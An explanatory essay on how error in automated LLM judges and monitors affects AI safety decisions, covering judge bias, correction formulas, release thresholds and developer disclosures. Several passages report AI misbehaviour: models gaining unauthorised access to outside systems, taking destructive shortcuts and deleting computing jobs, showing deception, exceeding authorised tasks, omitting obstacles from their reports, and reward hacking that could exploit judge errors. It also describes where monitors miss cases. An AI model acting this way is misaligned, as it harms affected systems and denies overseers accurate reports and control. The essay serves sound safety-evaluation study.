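# Automated judges and AI safety decisions: how much estimation error is tolerable

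## What an automated judge's score measures and how it goes wrong

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that labels or scores text written by another model. Developers and researchers use judges to test chatbots and AI agents for safety. They send hundreds or thousands of risky requests to the model under test, pass each response to a judge, and report the percentage that the judge marks as harmful. That percentage helps them decide whether to release a model, which training method to keep and which safeguards to add. People used to do this grading, and their labels are still the usual standard for correctness. Judges are far cheaper and faster, but they make mistakes, and grading more responses does not remove all of the resulting error from the percentage. The amount of error that is tolerable in a safety decision depends first on what the percentage measures.

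### From a prompt to a percentage

Most judges are general-purpose models working from written instructions. The judge prompt in *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), a study of safety behaviour across languages, is four sentences long. The judge is given a question and an answer, and told to reply only YES if the answer is safe or NO if it "contains harmful, unethical, or unsafe content". Refusals and incoherent text count as safe, so a model that breaks down and produces gibberish will get a high safety score.

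The judge in *SafePro* (2026), a safety test for AI agents doing professional work, receives the task, the type of harm, the bad outcome the task's designers had in mind, written criteria for safe and unsafe conduct (the rubric), and the agent's response and actions. It returns a verdict of "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a short reason. The judge in *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) instead returns a number from 0 for a clear refusal to 1 for full cooperation with a forbidden request, and its rubric describes each band of the scale. An evaluator who wants a percentage from such scores must also choose a cut-off.

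A judge's scores also depend on how its instructions are worded. When Hu and colleagues paraphrased their judge's instructions, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.91 when the judge saw just the final answers, but only 0.67 when it also saw the model's reasoning.

The raw score is then the percentage of responses the judge flags, so 130 flagged responses out of 1,000 give a score of 13%. A "positive" here is a response judged or known to be harmful, which can confuse readers used to work on accuracy, where a positive is usually a correct answer.

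### Why judges replaced people

A person can apply the same rubric, but at a much higher cost. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) gives illustrative costs of $5 for a human judgement and $0.01 or less for an automated one. At those rates, grading 10,000 responses costs $50,000 with people and at most $100 with an automated judge. These are round figures, not measured prices, and an expert reading a long agent transcript could well cost more than $5. But the gap is several hundredfold, so it would still be large if the figures were moderately wrong.

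Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, supplied the evidence that made automated judging accepted. They wrote 80 two-part questions (MT-Bench), collected answers from six chatbots, and asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, which answer in a pair was better. Leaving out ties, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with the human choice 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. GPT-4's agreement with humans dropped to about 70% when the two chatbots were close in quality. With ties counted, the overall figures fall to 66% for GPT-4 and 63% for humans.

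The questions covered writing, coding, mathematics and similar tasks, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that their work "largely neglects safety". They had shown that GPT-4 could pick the more helpful of two answers about as reliably as a graduate student, which is a different task from recognising a harmful answer. Agreement of around 80% is nevertheless used to justify automated safety grading. Hu and colleagues, for example, justify GPT-4o as their safety judge with a figure of "over 80%" from SORRY-Bench, a later benchmark of harmful requests. MT-Bench remains the most widely used test of judges, according to *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026).

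### Two ways to be wrong

A judge can make two kinds of error, passing a harmful response or flagging a harmless one, and a single agreement figure doesn't separate them. Telling them apart requires a standard for what counts as harmful, normally careful human labelling. Because people also disagree, the standard needs a fixed way of settling disputes. The true rate is the share of responses that are harmful by the standard the evaluator has adopted.

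*Sensitivity* is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags. *Specificity* is the share of harmless responses that it passes, and the false-positive rate is one minus specificity. *Youden's index*, or J, is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that flags 30% of responses at random has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, so its J is 0 and its verdicts provide no information about which responses are harmful.

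A high agreement rate can hide a large difference between a judge's rates of missed harms and false alarms. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) takes all its harmful-response rates from one GPT-4o-mini judge, which agreed with human labels on 93% of a 200-response check. The judge marked 100 of those responses unsafe and the humans marked 112, so the 14 disagreements must be 13 missed harms and one false alarm.

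The imbalance can be far worse. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, covers 14 judges that recognised over 96% of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of wrong ones. If a wrong output counts as the positive, those rates give a J of roughly 0.2. Yet such a judge would match the human labels about 92% of the time on a test set where 95% of the outputs are correct. J, unlike plain accuracy, doesn't change with the mix of good and bad responses in the test set, as long as the two error rates hold steady. For this reason, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend J for comparing how common a behaviour is in different models.

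### The raw-score equation

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, and grades 1,000 responses of which 100 are harmful. It flags 85 of the harmful ones. It also flags 5% of the 900 harmless ones, which is another 45. The raw score is 130 in 1,000, or 13%, against a true rate of 10%. The same count for any judge and any true rate gives:

*expected raw score = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)*

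The first term is the harm the judge catches and the second is its false alarms. "Expected" means the average over many samples of responses. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives a shorter version:

*expected raw score = (1 − specificity) + J × true rate*

The reported rate rises in a straight line with the true rate. The intercept is the false-positive rate, which is the rate reported for a model that never does anything harmful, and the slope is J. For the judge above, the reported rate is 5% plus 0.8 times the true rate.

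| True rate | Harm caught | False alarms | Expected raw score | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 5% | +5 |
| 1% | 0.85% | 4.95% | 5.8% | +4.8 |
| 10% | 8.5% | 4.5% | 13% | +3 |
| 25% | 21.25% | 3.75% | 25% | 0 |
| 50% | 42.5% | 2.5% | 45% | −5 |
| 80% | 68% | 1% | 69% | −11 |

The same judge therefore overstates low rates and understates high ones. At a true rate of 1%, its score is nearly six times too high, and most of the responses it flags are false alarms. At 80%, a rate that a successful attack on a model's safeguards might produce, few responses are harmless, so the judge misses more harmful responses than it flags harmless ones by mistake.

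The two errors cancel where the missed harms equal the false alarms, that is, where (1 − sensitivity) × true rate = (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate). Solving for the true rate gives the crossing point:

*crossing point = (1 − specificity) ÷ [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)]*

Here that is 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 25%. The score is correct at that point only because the two kinds of mistake cancel out, and the judge still mislabels 7.5% of the responses. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same formula for this point for accuracy scores, with correct answers as the positives. In their example, a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones overestimates the accuracy of every model whose true accuracy is below 75%.

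An evaluator who knew both of the judge's error rates could calculate the true rate from the observed rate. In practice the evaluator has to estimate the error rates, which depend on both the judge and the kind of response it is judging, so they can shift when the model under test changes.

### Random error and bias

A reported score can differ from the true rate because of random error and bias. Random error arises because the evaluator graded one sample of responses and not another. Its typical size is the standard error, which is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a share *p* of *n* independent responses, so it shrinks as the sample grows. Bias is the error that remains however many responses the judge grades.

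For the same judge and a model with a true rate of 10%, the standard error is 3.4 percentage points with 100 responses, 1.1 with 1,000, and 0.03 with a million. The bias is 3 points at every sample size. A raw score of 13% from 100 responses has a conventional 95% interval (about two standard errors each way) of 6% to 20%, which includes the true rate. With a million responses, the interval is 12.9% to 13.1%, which excludes it. The evaluator then has a very precise estimate of how often this judge flags this model, but the estimate of harm is still 3 points too high. The judge's own error is therefore the one that matters at scale, because grading is cheap enough to use samples so large that the random error almost disappears.

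In *MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety testing, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 graded the same 190 conversation turns with the same prompt. GPT-4o found compliance with the harmful request in 23 turns (12.1%), and GPT-5.2 found it in 9 (4.7%). They disagreed on 14 turns, all of which GPT-4o marked as compliant. At most one of the two rates can be correct. Sampling error cannot explain the gap because both models graded identical text, and a larger sample would have made both estimates more precise without bringing them together.

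Saha and colleagues point out that a judge can score the same response differently from one run to the next. These random errors don't average out over a large test. If a judge has a 5% chance of flagging any harmless response on any run, its specificity is 0.95, and it adds as many false alarms to the count, on average, as a judge that flags the same 5% of harmless responses every time. Grading each response three times and taking the majority verdict would cut that 5% to under 1%, but only if the errors are independent between runs.

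Repeating an evaluation does little to correct a judge that is consistently wrong. Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges, comparing pairs of answers in both orders. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for self-consistency across repeated runs, the highest of the judges tested for it, but it favoured one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge.

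### Common causes of judge error

Researchers also use "bias" for the particular tendencies that produce these errors, and the list has changed little since 2023. Google's guidance on auditing judges includes length, answer order, polish and formatting, and a preference for related models, as Lagonsin (2026) reported in October in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*.

Automated judges were notorious for favoring longer answers. Zheng and colleagues padded answers by restating a list in other words, and GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 judged the padded answers better in 91% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-4. This bias seems to have faded. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, though they tried only one prompt. Bias from the order of the answers has not faded as much. They measured it as the distance from an even split between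 first and second place, which ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Order bias arises when a judge compares two answers, so it cannot distort a count of responses graded one at a time.

Tone and style can change a judge's verdict even when they don't change how safe a response is. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 judges to pick the safer of two responses that were identical except that one began with an apology. The right answer was always a tie, but most judges leaned towards the apology, and GPT-4 Turbo chose it almost every time. Those models are now old, and the test compared pairs of responses rather than scoring each one separately. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) is closer to ordinary safety grading. It found that rewriting responses as stories increased a judge's miss rate on unsafe responses by as much as 0.24, with almost no effect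 on human judgments. If a model began answering in stories and the sensitivity of the judge in the table fell by that much, from 0.85 to 0.61, the raw score at a true rate of 10% would fall from 13% to 10.6%, making the model look safer even though its true rate hadn't changed.

Judges also tend to favour their own output. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the effect. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the preference persists when judges grade against a rubric. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) collects several studies in which judges also favoured models from the same developer, and includes a warning that naive comparisons confuse favouritism with a real difference in quality. In *SafePro*,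 however, three models judged agents built on the same set of models, and none rated itself safer than the others.

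## Which safety decisions rest on automated scores, and the case for relying on them

Safety tests help a developer decide whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to ship with it and what the next round of safety training should target, according to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026). They also support public claims. When Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests.

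In October 2023 Anthropic still relied mainly on paid crowdworkers, who talked to two models and picked the more helpful or less harmful reply (*Challenges in evaluating AI systems*, 2023). By April 2026 it was making "extensive use of Claude models as graders, monitors, or scorers", according to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risks of its Claude Mythos Preview model. A monitor is a judge that reads a model's transcripts, in training or in real use, and flags the suspicious ones.

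### Releasing a model or holding it back

A developer can err by releasing a model that fails the safety standard (a false release) or by holding back one that meets it (a false hold). Missed harms make false releases more likely, and false alarms make false holds more likely.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 after tests found a rate of misaligned behaviour (conduct its developer did not intend) about as low as its predecessor's. The tests also found increases in a few areas, including overly independent action when the model operates a computer. In the system card, the document a developer publishes to describe a model's tests, Anthropic concluded that none of the increases was large enough to affect the decision to release the model. That conclusion depends on the grader's accuracy, since an increase will look small if the grader misses most cases of the new behaviour.

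Anthropic made the opposite choice with its next big model, Claude Mythos Preview, this time because of a jump in its capabilities. It kept the model from general release and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The model's alignment results were good, and Anthropic thought it the best-aligned model it had released so far. The decision therefore rested on capability, and capability tests often need no judge, because a program can check whether an attempted break-in worked.

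An earlier decision, to give Mythos Preview to Anthropic's own staff, had gone less well. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had not known how risky the model was when it first did so. The most worrying behaviour in that early period appeared in complex internal work, not in the evaluation suite. A more accurate judge might not have helped if the tests never produced the behaviour.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* organises its argument about misalignment into eight claims. The claim that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed has four lines of support: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the details of the training used, and the alignment assessment. The alignment assessment relies on judge scores most directly. But Anthropic's April case for its training process also relied on automated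 monitors, so an error shared by its judges could weaken more than one of the four. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold for dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. People make the final choice, but they still have to decide what counts as "sufficiently" minimized and how much error to accept in the measurements they rely on.

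### The GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 decisions

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did poorly on alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). These tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

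A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November with a companion model, Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, but developers who use the models without those instructions may not get the benefit.

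The reported reasons for the September decision do not include who or what graded the tests, so it is hard to say how much grading errors could have mattered. Recognising deception usually takes judgement, so an automated judge is a plausible grader. If GPT-6.1's style set off false alarms, the decision to hold it back could have been a mistake. A judge might also have tended to miss GPT-6.2's omissions because of how they were phrased, in which case "about the same" could conceal a decline. Such errors might account for a narrow shortfall, but not a large one.

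OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, places alignment testing at the internal deployment stage, before a model reaches the public. The company says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. Slower releases at least give people time to read some of the transcripts.

### Choosing safeguards

Test results also determine how much protection a model gets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) concludes that Astra is the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. At that level, the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

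Anthropic tests for harmful outputs as one of several layers of protection, which also include writing usage policies, influencing training, enforcing the policies in real time and looking for new kinds of misuse. Enforcement depends heavily on machine grading because there is so much traffic. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) described how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation straight after responding. Claude states whether the request might be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should look at it and whether Claude refused. Since June, this has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and Anthropic has used it to improve its other classifiers (models that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless). Errors in Claude's assessments can also carry over into the safeguards they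 help to shape.

Gaps in automated classifiers can also last for months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* mentions an eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers that the company did not notice at the time. After disclosing the gap, Anthropic revised its earlier rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons.

### Keeping a checkpoint and choosing what to train on next

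Developers have to make more decisions during training than at release, and make them faster. They save versions of the model (checkpoints) as training proceeds, choose which one to keep, and choose the next data or method. These choices can rest on a single judge, as the results in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* did.

Anthropic has also automated the choice of method. For *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), it had Claude work on ten kinds of alignment failure, such as violating privacy, one at a time. Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and used them to train models to do better on public benchmarks. For all ten failures, it found fixes that improved the benchmark scores without reducing the models' capabilities. If a judge produces such a score, a process that keeps the changes that raise it can also keep changes that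 exploit the judge's errors.

Some of the training for Mythos Preview started from human observation instead. After the worrying behaviour in internal use, Anthropic added exercises that penalised the model for giving itself extra access and for taking destructive shortcuts. It built these exercises without repeatedly checking them against its evaluations. It also avoids training directly against its monitors and audits, so that good results on them remain informative.

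OpenAI would add a decision about whether to continue training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that an aspiration and accepts that matching those industries' rigour will be hard. If a safety case includes judge scores, it should also include the judges' error rates.

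### Whether a new model is safer than the last

A claimed improvement is easier to believe when it is large. In one test of destructive actions, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25.0% of the time, Opus 4.6 8.2% and Mythos Preview 0.8%, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, part of an online digest of the Mythos Preview system card.

If a judge graded that test, its false-positive rate for Mythos Preview could hardly have been above 0.8%, because false alarms alone would have produced a higher score. But the judge could still have missed many failures. If it raised no false alarms but caught only one failure in ten, a true rate of 8% would appear as 0.8%. For missed failures to explain the whole improvement over Opus 4.6, however, the judge's sensitivity would have to have fallen about tenfold between the two models. That is possible if the new model fails in unfamiliar ways, but it would be a dramatic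 change.

Automated scores are harder to rely on when the differences are small. Anthropic also runs an automated behavioural audit scored by Claude models. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, Mythos Preview scored about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour and 1.05 for cooperation with misuse, according to the digest's *Automated Behavioral Audit*. Scores this close to the best possible score leave the next model little room to improve, and a change of a few hundredths could easily come from error in the judge.

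### What developers disclose about their judges' errors

Readers could correct a published score if they knew the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Anthropic has published something close to these for several automated checks. The table's monitor figures come from Anthropic's April update, and its self-assessment figures come from Zhang and colleagues, who tested self-assessment on Claude Fable 5.

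| Automated check | Material checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training monitor | Known reward hacks (ways to earn reward without doing the task properly) | Detected about 90% of the hacks |
| Monitor that reads only the model's output | Synthetic reasoning from a model playing a misaligned character | Flagged 72% |
| Monitor that reads only the model's output | Internal traffic | Flagged 1.2% |
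| Monitor that reads prompt and output | Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | Flagged 100% |
| Monitor that reads prompt and output | Internal traffic | Flagged 1% |
| Self-assessment | Conversations that a stronger classifier flagged | Flagged 78% (94% of high-priority ones) |
| Self-assessment | Conversations that the stronger classifier passed | Flagged 1% |

These numbers are more useful than a score alone. Nearly all internal traffic is presumably harmless, so the share that a monitor flags is a rough upper bound on its false-positive rate. Sensitivity is harder to estimate, because the 72% and the 100% come from artificial examples and real misbehaviour might look different.

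The figures for self-assessment compare one model with another, so they leave out any harm that both models miss. Even a 1% false-positive rate produces many false alarms when harm is rare. If the stronger classifier would flag one conversation in 1,000, self-assessment of 100,000 conversations would catch 78 of the 100 flagged ones and add 999 others. Only about 7% of its flags would be right by the classifier's standard. That is acceptable for a first filter followed by better checks, but using the same flags to estimate the percentage of harmful conversations would give a figure about eleven times the classifier's.

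Later filtering can also discard what a good first filter catches. Anthropic's internal monitoring has a second stage that discards 95% of the flags from the monitor that reads prompt and output, so that researchers see only the most worrying cases. Anthropic tested this stage by slipping in five transcripts from an internal exercise. Four came through, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The company also said that it regularly changes the second-stage filters without measuring the effect on sensitivity. In two real incidents, Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but the second stage failed to bring them to researchers' attention.

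Anthropic reported a manual check of the judges that score its behavioural audit and monitor its training. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they picked by random sampling, text searches or other methods that didn't depend on a model's scores. This is essential because reading only flagged transcripts can't reveal the ones a judge missed. The researchers did not observe many important misses, which is reassuring, but the check was small. At five minutes a transcript, 30 hours of reading covers 360 transcripts. The finding also isn't a number, so it can't be used in a correction formula. Anthropic also automatically checks training exercises for flaws before the model uses them. The company hasn't quantified how well this works, and knows that some flawed exercises got through.

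A detection rate is also different from a tolerance, which is a decision about how low the rate can be before the evidence stops counting. Anthropic came close to stating a tolerance when it listed errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It judged the errors acceptable for a model as capable as Mythos Preview, but said the same standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models". This implies that the tolerable error shrinks as models become more capable, but the statement gives no figure.

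### What outside assessors say about the evidence

Outsiders have had trouble checking this sort of evidence for years. In *HELM Safety*, Stanford researchers Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) tested 24 models on five public safety benchmarks and used a language model to score four of the five. They complained that the UK's AI Safety Institute had published results for five unnamed models, and that the wider research community couldn't corroborate the pre-release tests that outside organisations ran for Anthropic and OpenAI.

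METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Reviewers who work only from a written report can test its argument, but they can't test the automated judges because they can't relabel the transcripts.

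Before the April update, a METR staff member spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new ones, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

Both companies have since promised outsiders more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said it couldn't publish all of the relevant evidence because some would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

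Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, wants such assessments to verify or falsify specific safety claims. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments "may not amount to much" if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. A claim about a judge's sensitivity would suit this approach well, because an assessor with access to the transcripts could check it on a random sample.

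There are also doubts about the underlying science. Huo (2026) reported for NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there are many questions about the state of the field and its independence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, called the measurement of AI safety "still relatively immature" in its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, points out that a model's ability to spot errors planted in published laboratory protocols does not show that it can help someone fix a failed experiment, even if the judge scores every answer correctly. Similarly, a correct count of harmful replies to test prompts does not measure harm in ordinary use.

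In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the August report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had so far made what seemed like good decisions about what to release, given what they knew at the time. Good decisions are weak evidence that the scores behind them were good enough, because withholding a safe model looks prudent from outside and the harm from releasing an unsafe one may take time to appear.

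### The argument for cheap evaluation

Developers have a serious case for relying on judges despite these weaknesses:

1. Harmful behaviour is varied and often rare, so evaluators need to examine a very large number of responses.
2. People cannot read that many.
3. Models change every week or faster during training, so people would fall behind even if they could keep up with a single version.
4. Without automated grading, therefore, most of what models do would go unmeasured.

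A 2026 search by Anthropic supports the first two premises. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests, because a configuration error connected the tests to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for further cases. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

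If each incident appeared in only one transcript, a random sample of 10,000 would have had about a 1 in 12,000 chance of including any of them. At one minute per transcript, one person working full-time would take about 77 years to read the 9.2 million flagged transcripts.

The second premise holds for the largest tests but not for many ordinary ones. If a quarter of attacks on a model succeed, 400 hand-labelled responses will measure the rate with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. At the illustrative price of $5 a label from Saha and colleagues, that costs $2,000. Three of the four benchmarks that Kaiyom and colleagues scored by machine contain 871 prompts in total, so people could label one response to each for about $4,400 per model. The fourth has 38,961 prompts and would cost about $195,000.

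Human grading has problems too. Anthropic found in 2023 that ratings varied with the raters' creativity and motivation, and that the work could expose them to harmful material. These are reasons to limit human grading, but they don't show that a developer can do without it.

The third premise fits training better than release. OpenAI planned GPT-6.1 for October and released GPT-6.2 in November. In a month, one person can label nearly 2,000 responses at five minutes each. An automated researcher that trains one model after another leaves no such gap between models. Developers also can't always wait until release to check a model carefully, because staff may use it earlier. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview before the company understood its risks. Rapid change is also a problem for automated judging, because a judge's error rates can shift with each new model.

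The argument is strongest when a judge is searching for harm. A false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time, and each real discovery is valuable whatever the judge's error rates are. Misses are still a problem. Anthropic's first search for the hacking incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and relied on an AI agent to find the relevant ones. The search missed a set that also involved internet access, and the fourth incident was in that set. Anthropic came across it in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The argument is weaker when a developer turns the flags into a percentage and compares it with a safety standard, because false alarms and misses both directly affect the percentage.

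### Whether a biased score is better than an admitted gap

Critics can accept all three premises and still reject the practice, arguing that a wrong score may do more damage than no score. People can be careful about something they know they haven't measured, but a reassuring score takes away their reason to be careful.

Anthropic described a case of this in 2023. Some of its models scored exactly 0, meaning no bias, on a test of social stereotypes, and the team felt optimistic about its progress. Then one of the test's developers asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, and it turned out they weren't. The test was multiple-choice and didn't use a judge, but a judge that counts refusals and gibberish as safe could mislead a team in the same way.

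A large sample can make the damage worse. Suppose a developer will release a model only if fewer than 5% of its responses to a set of risky prompts are harmful, and the true rate is 8%. Its judge has a specificity of 0.99 but a sensitivity of only 0.4. Out of 100,000 responses, the judge flags 3,200 of the 8,000 harmful ones and 920 of the harmless ones, for a raw score of 4.1%. The conventional 95% interval, 4.0% to 4.2%, is entirely below the limit, so the developer confidently makes a false release. Without a score, it might still have released the model, but it couldn't have cited a precise measurement as the reason.

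The objection assumes that admitting a gap in the evidence makes people cautious. Under commercial pressure it may not, and a developer can easily say "we found no evidence of harm" about a model nobody has tested. The poor judge in the example was also useful because it found 3,200 harmful responses that the developer could study and try to prevent, while hand-labelling 400 responses would find only about 32.

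But those 400 labels would typically put the harmful rate at about 8%, with an interval of roughly 5.3% to 10.7%. Although this estimate is much less precise than the judge's, it would have stopped the release, and the labels would have cost $2,000.

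## Working out how much error a decision can bear

The judge in the last example underestimated the model's true rate by about 4 points, which was enough to cause a false release. If the true rate had been 30%, the same judge would have underestimated it by 17 points. Its raw score of 12.7% would still have been far over the 5% limit, and the developer would rightly have held the model back. So no single error tolerance suits every decision. An error changes the decision only when it moves the estimate across the limit, and how much that matters depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

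### The cost of each mistake

Let *p* be the probability, given everything the developer knows, that the model fails the safety standard. C(release) is the cost of a false release and C(hold) the cost of a false hold, each measured against the correct decision. Releasing the model has an expected cost of *p* × C(release), and holding it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C(hold). Releasing is the cheaper choice when

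*p × C(release) < (1 − p) × C(hold)*

Collecting the terms in *p* gives the break-even rule:

*release only if p < C(hold) ÷ [C(hold) + C(release)]*

If releasing an unsafe model is 20 times as bad as holding back a safe one, the developer should release a model only if the probability that it is unsafe is below 1/21, or 4.8%.

| Cost of a false release (false hold = 1) | Release only if the probability of being unsafe is below |
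|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 20 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

Doctors can use the same reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic rule, which is to treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Replacing "treat" with "hold" and "disease" with "unsafe" gives the release rule.

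Few developers could quantify the harm from either error, but the rule can also be used in reverse, to infer how someone weighs the two errors from the risk they would accept. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. This implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as a needless biopsy. Likewise, a developer that would release a model with a 10% chance of being unsafe is treating a false release as at most nine times as bad as a false hold. Outsiders can dispute that ratio even if nobody can quantify the harm.

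The rule also treats every false release as equally harmful, although a model at 2.1% is much less dangerous than one at 20% when the limit is 2%. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the harm assigned to each error must not depend on the probability, or the calculation will count the probability twice. A developer could make this mistake by rating the harm of a false release as low because the model is probably safe, and then multiplying that rating by a low probability that it is unsafe. Djulbegovic and colleagues also note that doctors have not used the classic rule widely, because its thresholds looked implausibly different from those seen in practice.

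The developer suffers most of the losses from a false hold, but the public may suffer much of the harm from a false release, so a developer that counts only its own losses will set the limit on *p* too high. The rule also assumes that the decision can't wait. If it can, the developer may do better to label more responses before deciding.

### Margin against error

Metrologists, who study measurement, have long had to decide whether an item meets a specification when the measurement might be wrong. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) separates the limit on the true value from the limit on the measured value and calls the gap a guard band. Without a guard band, an item that measures exactly at the limit has about a 50% chance of failing the specification. A guard band of two standard errors keeps the chance that an accepted item fails to at most 2.3%, if the errors follow a normal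 (bell-shaped) distribution.

Whom a margin protects depends on which mistake is worse. In the guide's example of a 100 km/h speed limit, police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue tickets only for readings of about 107 km/h or more. This margin protects the driver because a false accusation is the worse mistake, whereas a safety margin for a model protects the people who would be exposed to it.

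Suppose a developer will accept a harmful response rate of at most 2%. After correcting the judge's raw score for its known error rates, the developer estimates a rate of 1.5%, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. The estimate is 1.67 standard errors below the limit. A model with a true rate of 2% would get an estimate this low about 5% of the time.

That figure assumes the correction removed all the bias. If the judge may still underestimate by 0.4 points, a model with a true rate of 2% could average 1.6%, and it would then score 1.5% or less about 37% of the time. OIML's guard bands don't cover this, because the guide assumes the evaluator has already corrected for every known significant bias.

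A small mistake about the judge can bias the corrected estimate by 0.4 points. Take the judge from the first section, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, and a model whose true rate of harmful responses is 2%. The estimate will be 0.4 points low if the judge's sensitivity has dropped to 0.69 without the developer noticing, or if the true false-positive rate is 4.67% and the developer assumes 5%. An error of a third of a point in the false-positive rate biases the estimate as much as an error of 16 points in sensitivity, because 98% of the responses are harmless. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, derive the general ratio between these two errors when both are small. It is the true rate to one minus the true rate, or 2 to 98 here.

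A developer can allow for bias by subtracting the largest plausible bias from the limit before applying the margin for random error. The table uses the 2% limit and a margin of 1.67 standard errors, which matches the 4.8% break-even probability when the score is the only evidence.

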